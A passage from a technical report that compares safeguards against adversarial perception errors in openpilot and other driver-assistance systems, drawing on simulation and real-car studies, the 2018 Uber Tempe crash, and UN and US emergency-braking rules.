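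AEB nevertheless prevented about 40% of these accidents. According to Chen and colleagues, the car's acceleration towards the lead vehicle triggered AEB, which stopped the car before it left its lane. On an empty road nothing would have triggered AEB, so it would probably have prevented few or none of these accidents.

When both outputs were wrong, the independent source eliminated forward collisions, but 58.33% of runs still ended with the car leaving its lane or hitting a vehicle beside it.

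### When safeguards get in each other's way

A driver should add protection, especially against errors that AEB does not monitor for. The next table shows the share of accidents prevented as the researchers added safeguards to the driver.

| Safeguards | Distance errors | Curvature errors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | 40.00% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
| Driver and command limits | 45.00% | 45.83% | 38.33% |
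| Driver, command limits and AEB using the network's output | 50.83% | 47.27% | 50.00% |
| Driver, command limits and AEB using an independent source | 100% | 53.33% | 51.67% |

Each added safeguard helped under distance errors. Under combined errors, the driver alone did best, preventing 83 of 120 accidents, while the full set of safeguards prevented only 60 or 62, depending on AEB's source.

Chen and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to AEB's priority. Most accidents under combined errors involved the car leaving its lane, where steering helps more than braking. For example, a driver may start to steer back when the car drifts left while closing on the vehicle ahead. If AEB then brakes and overrides the driver, the car slows down but may still leave its lane.

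The results with an independent source fit this explanation. AEB braked in 50 of the 120 runs, and the driver steered in only 15, compared with 39 when the driver was alone. The results with the network's output fit it less well, because AEB braked in only 15 runs but there were 23 more accidents than with the driver alone. Even if AEB had ruined the driver's response every time it braked, that would leave eight of those accidents unexplained.

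The command limits may be part of that explanation. With the driver and the limits but no AEB, prevention was only 38.33%, so most of the drop occurred even without AEB. Adding AEB to this pair improved the result. The driver braked in 59% of runs with the limits and 64% without them, and steered in 32.5% either way. The driver therefore still reacted with the limits in place, but those reactions prevented far fewer accidents. The paper does not explain this result, which is surprising given the limits' low priority.

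The results are good evidence that a combination of safeguards can perform worse than one of them alone, but weaker evidence that AEB's priority is the cause. Researchers could test this directly by repeating the runs with AEB controlling only the brakes and the driver keeping control of the steering.

The researchers also trained a small network to take over when its own speed and steering commands differed too much from openpilot's, and gave it correct sensor data, including the true distance. When openpilot's distance data was wrong, this learned safeguard cut forward collisions from 82.5% of runs to 1.67%, but the share of runs in which the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it rose from 17.5% to 65.83%. Overall, it prevented only 32.5% of accidents.

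### How much depends on the driver's reaction time

At 50 mph, a car travels about 56 metres in the 2.5 seconds before the simulated driver reacts. Chen and colleagues repeated the driver-only runs with other reaction times, three of which appear here:

| Reaction time | Distance errors | Curvature errors | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 seconds | 53.33% | 77.50% | 70.83% |
| 2.5 seconds | 40.00% | 48.33% | 69.17% |
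| 3.5 seconds | 41.67% | 40.00% | 53.33% |

A fast reaction helped most with curvature errors, because a car can leave its lane quickly. With distance errors, even a driver who reacted in one second failed to prevent almost half of the accidents.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) notes that the time drivers take to regain control depends strongly on conditions. How well they then respond depends on what else they are looking at or thinking about, and on whether they understand what is happening. The simulated driver detected every trigger, always chose the planned response and began it exactly on time, so the results may overstate what a distracted person could do.

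Ordinary driving could also have triggered the driver's steering rule, because openpilot came within half a metre of a lane line in four of the six scenarios even without an attack.

### How far the results reach

The percentages describe what happens after a patch has already deceived the network. Many patches fail to do so, as the tests on commercial traffic-sign readers showed. A carmaker therefore cannot use the simulation to estimate how often a printed patch would cause a crash. The simulation is better suited to comparing safeguards, because it exposed them all to the same errors.

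The assumption of a perfect independent source is more generous, because real sensors miss objects and detect things that are not there. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) describes a prototype in which radar finds a possible obstacle and a camera checks that part of the image. The prototype braked for every staged threat, but it also braked in all three sessions staged without one. Three sessions are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, but they show that AEB sensitive enough to catch every threat can also brake unnecessarily. Chen and colleagues' prevention figures count only accidents, so they do not include unnecessary braking.

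Openpilot also crashed without being deceived. In the scenario where the lead vehicle brakes suddenly to a stop, it crashed in 10 of 20 unattacked runs. Two other scenarios had one crash each, for a total of 12 crashes in 120 runs, or 10%. So some of the accidents in the attacked runs would probably have happened anyway. This makes it harder to measure how much harm the errors caused, but it matters less when comparing two versions of AEB in the same scenarios.

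For the driver alone under distance errors, the paper lists 51.17% forward collisions, 0.83% other accidents and 40.00% prevented, which adds up to 92% rather than 100%. The first figure is probably a misprint for 59.17%, which would correct the total and correspond to 71 of 120 runs, whereas 51.17% would be 61.4 runs. The 40.00% prevention figure appears again in the reaction-time results, so it is probably right.

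Small differences between configurations mean little, because the 120 runs for each error type are ten repetitions of only 12 situations. Some differences also go in an implausible direction. Under curvature errors, for example, a driver who reacted in 3 seconds prevented 52.5% of accidents, more than one who reacted in 2.5 seconds. The gap between 19.17% and 100% is far too large to dismiss for these reasons.

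Most runs were also on a dry road. When the researchers reduced friction by 75%, to roughly that of ice, the driver, command limits and AEB together prevented only 18.33% of accidents under curvature errors, down from 47.27%. In these runs AEB used the network's output.

### A shared camera can still catch other errors

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, reached a similar result for distance errors. They ran an older version of openpilot in the CARLA simulator, in four scenarios at 60 mph. Unlike the later study, they altered the camera images, so the network itself produced the wrong distances. Without safeguards, all 1,000 runs ended in a collision.

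For comparison, they also altered the acceleration commands that openpilot sent to the car, leaving the images unchanged. The table shows how many collisions the safeguards prevented in each case. A simulated driver and command limits were active throughout.

| What the researchers altered | AEB off | AEB shares openpilot's camera | AEB has its own camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | 17.4% | 17.4% | 51.3% |
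| Acceleration commands | 18.1% | 79.7% | – |

AEB with a shared camera prevented most collisions when only the commands were wrong, because the camera still measured the true gap and AEB could detect that the car was getting too close. It made no difference when the images were wrong. AEB that shares a camera can therefore be a good check on the software that acts on perception, but it is a poor check on perception itself. A carmaker could truthfully report that AEB stops four in five collisions after a cruise-control fault, but that figure would be almost no evidence of how well AEB works when the camera is deceived.

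AEB with its own camera braked in every run, but too late in 487 of 1,000. Zhou and colleagues attribute the delay to gradual changes in the car's speed and distance. Their test was also harsher than the later one, because the car was faster and they altered the images when doing so was most dangerous. The later study's 100% is therefore better read as a result for its particular scenarios than as what an independent source achieves in general.

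The two studies are not fully independent. Xugui Zhou and Homa Alemzadeh worked on both, both use similar AEB and driver models, and the later study took its distance errors from the earlier one. If the shared assumptions are wrong, both sets of results could be wrong in the same way.

### Two tests with real cars

Zhou and colleagues also tested a 2020 Lexus running openpilot. For safety, they replaced the vehicle ahead with a plastic-pipe frame that carried a picture of a car's rear and was pulled by two small robots. The Lexus followed the frame at a safe distance when the images were unaltered, but hit it when they were altered, even though the emergency-braking system had activated. The warning came about 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the impact, too late for a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react.

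*Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) reported an earlier test of wrong lane lines, using a 2019 Toyota Camry with openpilot installed. Openpilot steered the car, while Toyota's own system provided AEB and collision warnings. Researchers put cardboard boxes just outside the lane and fed wrong lane positions into openpilot at about 28 mph. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with these errors and in none of the ten runs without them.

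The safeguards failed for different reasons. The lane-departure warning did not sound because it used the same lane detector as the steering. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, when the boxes were less than 6 metres away. AEB never braked. The paper suggests that Toyota designed it to brake only when a collision was extremely likely, which avoids sudden braking in normal traffic. Cardboard boxes may also be harder for AEB to recognise than a car, so the test could understate how well AEB would protect against a real vehicle.

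The Camry had no lead vehicle, which supports the suspicion that AEB's 40% success against curvature errors in the 2025 simulation depended on having one.

In both tests, as in the simulations, a wrong output could lead to a collision even when the car had several safeguards, and a warning system gave little protection if it used the deceived perception or left the driver no time to act. But neither test used a printed pattern on the road or on another vehicle. In the Lexus, software added the pattern to the camera images, and in the Camry, the errors were added after the network had processed the image.

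### What better information cannot fix

Newer studies have tested monitors on driving networks that make ordinary mistakes, without an attacker. These studies help separate the value of good information from the value of a good response.

In *Argus*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) added a monitor to three driving networks in the CARLA simulator. The monitor predicts how the car and surrounding traffic will move over the next three seconds. If the prediction includes a collision or a missed stop signal, a simpler driving program takes over until the danger has passed. One version of the monitor used its own network to interpret camera images, while another received perfect information from the simulator.

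On a set of 220 routes, the camera-based monitor reduced collisions per kilometre by an average of 51.10%, and with perfect information the reduction was only 57.06%. About four collisions per kilometre remained. Perfect information includes where every vehicle is but not what its driver will do next, and the takeover program still has to find a safe manoeuvre. The camera-based monitor cut missed stop signals by 51.44%, and the one with perfect information eliminated them. This problem is simpler because a stop sign does not move.

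False alarms also persisted with better information. The researchers counted about 36% of the monitor's takeovers as unnecessary when it used camera images, and about 31% when it had perfect information.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) combines a separate detector, which compares camera and laser-scanner data, with fixed rules for rejecting dangerous paths. In simulation, this almost eliminated collisions with pedestrians and animals. But in some runs, the system found no acceptable way to continue and stopped the car, which is not always safe.

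### When the monitor borrows the lane from the network

A monitor that brakes for every obstacle will often brake for vehicles in other lanes. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by letting a monitor use some of the learned network's output. Their monitor uses a laser scanner and a conventional program that provably detects any obstacle tall enough for its distance. It then responds according to the network's lane lines, braking for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releasing the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignoring those beyond it.

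The proof covers obstacles the network missed, as long as they are not moving towards the car, the sensors work and the car stays below a calculated speed. It does not cover wrong lane lines. AEB had the same limitation in the 2025 simulations, where it could prevent forward collisions but could not keep the car in its lane.

Bansal and colleagues argue that using the lane lines preserves the guarantee because lane detection and obstacle detection are independent, by which they mean that neither uses the other's output. This falls short of independence in ISO 26262 because both detectors receive the same images and laser data, so a single misleading scene could produce both errors at once.

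Their formulas make it possible to compare the designs in that case. Suppose the network both misses an obstacle and reports the wrong lane lines. Let *a* be the chance that the wrong lane lines cause a failure by themselves, *b* the chance that an undetected obstacle does, and *c* the chance that the wrong lane lines mislead the monitor. With invented values of *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.5, the results are:

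| Design | Chance of failure when both outputs are wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | *a* + *b* − *ab* | 93% |
| Monitor without the network's lane lines | *a* | 30% |
| Monitor with the network's lane lines | *a* + *bc* − *abc* | 61.5% |

The paper describes the added risk as marginal and notes that neither monitor guarantees safety when the lane lines are wrong. Calling the risk marginal is reasonable if the two errors rarely occur together. But in the example car, the same network estimates both the distance and the lane path, so both could well be wrong at once. The monitor might then detect the truck correctly, place it in the next lane and release the accelerator instead of braking.

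## How do vehicles on the road separate perception from safety functions?

Openpilot, Mobileye and NVIDIA each separate perception from safety functions in a different place. Openpilot checks the commands that leave its software, Mobileye uses two sets of sensors, and NVIDIA runs two driving programs in parallel. Public information about these designs comes mostly from the companies and describes how each design is supposed to work, which is weaker evidence than a test.

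### Openpilot: a check on the commands

Openpilot, the software in the simulations and in the Lexus and Camry tests, uses a neural network to find the lead vehicle and the lane. It then sends steering, braking and acceleration commands to the car.

A separate microcontroller called the panda checks these commands. It connects openpilot to the CAN bus, the wiring the car's control units use to exchange messages. *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a blog post by openpilot's developer comma.ai, explains that the panda keeps a variable called "controls_allowed". Turning on cruise control sets the variable, and cancelling cruise control or pressing the brake clears it. Openpilot can send control messages to the car only while the variable is set. According to GitHub's *Welcome to panda*, the safety firmware now comes from a separate code repository, opendbc.

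*Safety*, a page of openpilot's documentation, lists two main requirements. The driver must always be able to take back control immediately, and the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react safely. To meet the second, comma.ai limits openpilot's commands according to ISO's standards for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control.

At the steering limit, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move 1 metre sideways. The car in the earlier lane example had 0.85 metres of space on each side, so at constant sideways acceleration it would reach the lane line in 0.9 × √0.85, or about 0.83 seconds. A wrong lane path could therefore take the car out of its lane without exceeding the limit. The simulated driver in the previous section needed 2.5 seconds to react, which would be too late. Comma.ai also monitors the driver for distraction, but acknowledges that an alert driver is "necessary,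 but not sufficient" for safe use.

The panda shares very little with the network. It has its own processor, and its checks depend on the commands, the pedals and the state of cruise control. An error in the lane path cannot corrupt those checks, but they cannot detect it either.

The car's own AEB, which stayed on in the Camry test, may be the only part of this arrangement that senses the road independently. comma.ai's safety page does not mention the car's AEB or give it any role in meeting the two requirements. The protection it gives an owner therefore depends on what the carmaker installed.

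Comma.ai says it observes ISO 26262 guidelines, applies strict coding rules to the safety-relevant parts, and tests the software in simulation, on hardware and in cars before each release. The page gives no ASIL for the network or the panda, and comma.ai offers openpilot with no warranty of fitness for any purpose. Its claim to observe the guidelines is much weaker than an independent assessor's confirmation that a part meets a particular ASIL.

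### Mobileye: two sets of sensors

Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, separates perception by type of sensor. Its *True Redundancy* describes two development vehicles, one that drives using only cameras and another using only radar and lidar (a laser scanner). In the combined production design, the camera subsystem is the "backbone" and the radar-lidar subsystem is the backup.

Each subsystem builds its own model of the surroundings. Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* explains that each model then passes separately through Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the company's driving rules. If the cameras misjudge the distance to a truck, the radar-lidar model can still have the correct distance, because it does not use camera images.

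The car still has to decide what to do when the subsystems disagree. Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, a trade-press account of a 2025 talk by Amnon Shashua, describes two approaches. For braking, the car can respond to a request from any one of its camera, radar or lidar, but false alarms then add up. If each sensor falsely requested braking once in 3,000 hours, and never at the same time as another, the car would brake unnecessarily about once in 1,000 hours.

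Mobileye calls its other approach Primary-Guardian-Fallback. Suppose the primary system proposes a lane path, the guardian judges whether it is acceptable, and the fallback supplies another path if the guardian rejects the first. A single error does not put the car on a wrong path:

- If only the primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its path and the car uses the fallback's correct one.
- If only the guardian is wrong, it rejects a correct path, and the car uses the fallback's path, which is also correct.
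- If only the fallback is wrong, the car never uses its path.

This ensures that a failure involves at least two subsystems. The method is useful for lane paths, where majority voting is difficult because two slightly different paths can both be acceptable. But if one worn lane marking misleads both the primary and the guardian, the car follows the wrong path.

The two sensor subsystems observe the same objects and apply the same driving rules. If those rules set the maximum braking of the vehicle ahead too low, both subsystems may accept a gap that is too short, even if both measure it perfectly.

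Mobileye claims that the chance of both subsystems missing a critical object is the product of each subsystem's chance of missing it. This is correct only if the misses are independent, which using different sensors makes more plausible but does not prove. Mobileye tests the subsystems in separate fleets, so to measure how often both would miss the same object, engineers also need data from cars that carry both sets of sensors.

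The company describes the benefit as a longer mean time between failures. That measure is not an ASIL, and it does not show which subsystem, if either, could carry an ASIL D requirement.

### NVIDIA: two driving programs

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software, which debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, runs an end-to-end AI model in parallel with conventional software. According to NVIDIA, the model, which learns to turn sensor data directly into a driving plan, does the "core driving", and the conventional software adds "redundancy and safety guardrails". The conventional software handles perception, prediction and planning as separate steps, so engineers can inspect the results of each step more easily than those of a single large model.

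A diagram in NVIDIA's product brief includes both a "validated" plan from the AI model and a fallback plan. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports that the car chooses the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the AI model's. Suppose the AI model fails to detect a stationary truck and outputs a plan to drive on. The conventional software can prevent the crash if its own perception detects the truck and it has the authority to reject the plan.

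How much the two programs share is therefore crucial. RoboHorizon reports that both run on a single Orin chip. If so, they depend on the same power supply and may compete for the same memory. RoboHorizon also reports that the car has no lidar, and the diagram has only one block for sensor data, so both programs may use the same cameras and receive the same misleading image. They may interpret it differently, but the "conventional" software may also use neural networks for perception.

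NVIDIA's clearest claim to a safety level is that the testing company TÜV SÜD certified its operating system, DriveOS 6.0, to ASIL D. The certification is valuable evidence that DriveOS separates memory and processor time between programs, but not that the perception software running on it is accurate.

NVIDIA also calls the conventional perception and planning software "safety-certified", a term that doesn't specify a standard or a level. The name Halos is ambiguous too. Turing Post, a technology newsletter, notes that NVIDIA uses it both for its whole safety framework and for the conventional software beside the AI model. A certificate for one part of Halos therefore may not cover the part that checks the AI model's plan.

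To judge this design, an outsider would need to know which sensors and networks the two programs share, and how often the conventional program catches a dangerous plan. NVIDIA's claims about architecture and certificates include neither piece of information.

### The Tempe crash: an emergency brake that was switched off

A separate emergency braking system gives no protection if it is disabled during automated driving. On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with factory-fitted automatic emergency braking (AEB), but the AEB switched off automatically whenever Uber's computer was driving.

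The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The system repeatedly changed its classification between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier positions each time, so it never correctly predicted her path.

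The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber's design allowed. In such cases, the system suppressed its response for one second and then, if a crash was still unavoidable, sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It relied on the operator to brake hard, but she was looking down until about a second before the impact, which happened at 39 mph.

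The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

#### Why the AEB was off

Volvo and Uber gave two reasons why the systems could not run together. Their radars operated on the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The brake controller also had no rule for deciding which command to follow if both systems sent a braking command.

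The radar problem illustrates the gap that Haworth found in the definition of a cascading failure. Each radar could work as its maker intended and still disturb the other. Giving the monitor its own sensor therefore created a new way for the two systems to interfere.

Both systems needed the same brake controller. Without a priority rule, a correct command from the AEB might have conflicted with a weaker command from Uber's computer. A priority rule would have settled the conflict, but the simulations in the previous section suggest that engineers also have to test whether the rule selects the better response.

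Switching off the AEB removed both conflicts but also the monitor. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of safety redundancy without fully replacing it.

#### What the AEB might have done

Volvo simulated the crash with its AEB active, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and crossing angle. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Slowing the car could prevent a collision even without a complete stop, because it gave her time to get out of the way.

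In the simulation, Volvo's AEB started braking 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's system recognised the emergency. Much of the difference in outcome therefore probably came from Volvo's system braking hard while Uber's held back.

The simulation is good evidence that the AEB could have helped, but the result of 17 out of 20 is probably optimistic. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at constant speed. The real crash happened at night, and the car approached at 45 mph, above the 43 mph maximum that the AEB's pedestrian function was designed for.

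Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with Volvo's AEB active. The companies had resolved both conflicts by then, within nine months of the crash. Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on a priority rule that depends on the circumstances. Uber also stopped suppressing emergency braking and changed how its software predicts the paths of pedestrians. In Uber's own simulation, a newer version of that software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and prevented the crash.

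### What regulators require

The table shows the status of the main UN and US rules in early December 2026.

| Rule | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 152 | AEB in cars and vans | In force since January 2020 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping | In force since January 2021 |
| UN Regulation 171 | Driver assistance with both speed and steering | In force since September 2024 |
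| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems | Awaiting the end of an objection period in January 2027 |
| US standard FMVSS 127 | AEB in cars and light trucks | Compliance due in September 2029, with a proposed delay to 2031 |

#### Automated driving and driver assistance

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that drive the car within its lane, and UN Regulation 171 covers systems that assist a driver who remains responsible. Regulation 171's approval checks include a simulated unit failure, which can show how the car responds when a camera stops working, but not when a working camera records a misleading pattern.

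According to the Council of the European Union, proposals to amend both regulations, as well as Regulation 152, were due for a decision in June 2026. A carmaker therefore has to check the amended text to find out whether either of the first two requires a second perception path.

The newest UN rules cover fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved them in June 2026. They consist of a UN Regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals and a parallel Global Technical Regulation. In July, the United Nations (2026) formally notified those countries of the first, draft Regulation 185. Unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, it will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027.

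According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules, the parallel regulation requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and document a comprehensive safety case. They must also monitor their vehicles in service and report on them.

The summary does not mention any particular arrangement of sensors. A separate perception path could be a strong part of the safety case, and tests with deceptive patterns could support it. But under a general duty to make a safety case, the manufacturer decides whether to propose such measures, and the authority decides whether the case is convincing without them.

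#### Emergency braking

UN Regulation 152, as published in Spain's official gazette, the BOE, defines AEB as a system that automatically detects an imminent forward collision and activates the brakes. Because the definition does not name a sensor, it does not prevent a carmaker from using the same camera and network for AEB and cruise control, as the example car does.

Regulators have paid more attention to unnecessary braking. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* lists a September 2021 supplement that improved the assessment of robustness against false reactions and added provisions for switching AEB off automatically. A UN working party returned to AEB's reliability and performance in January 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Emergency Braking and Lane Departure Warning Systems* (2026).

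The US standard, FMVSS 127, also sets requirements for performance rather than design. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires AEB to respond to other vehicles at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h. In one test, the car approaches a stopped dummy vehicle at up to 80 km/h and must stop without touching it and without any help from the driver. The standard does not require AEB to have a sensor or perception path separate from the driving functions.

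Its tests do not include deliberate visual deception either, such as a printed image that could mislead a camera. The main test equipment is a dummy vehicle, adult and child mannequins, and a steel plate of the kind that covers holes in the road. The plate is the closest thing to a deceptive object, because it can produce a strong radar reflection even though a car can safely drive over it. The car must not brake hard for it.

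The car in the truck example, travelling at 72 km/h, could therefore pass a stopped-vehicle test at that speed and still hit the truck with the printed pattern.

FMVSS 127 also requires AEB to detect its own malfunctions, including poor performance caused by a blocked sensor, and to warn the driver. This helps if mud covers the camera, but a pattern on a truck can cause a wrong distance estimate without blocking the camera. A system could therefore meet this requirement and still not warn the driver of the error.

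The standard's start date is uncertain. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) explains that the regulator, NHTSA, issued the standard in May 2024 and made limited changes that November. A carmakers' association challenged it in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since February 2025.

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers to meet its automatic emergency braking (AEB) mandate from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. The agency is still asking for comments, although the title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests that the delay is final. As a technical reason for the delay, NHTSA cites preliminary tests of 2025 models, in which AEB had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The proposal would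 also add procedures for checking that AEB can detect a malfunction and alert the driver.

One exception in FMVSS 127 is relevant to the Tempe crash. A manufacturer may allow automatic emergency braking (AEB) to switch off when the driver activates another vehicle system that would have a "negative ancillary impact on AEB operation". Radar interference from an automated driving system could arguably qualify. The exception does not require the other system to provide equivalent emergency braking while AEB is off.
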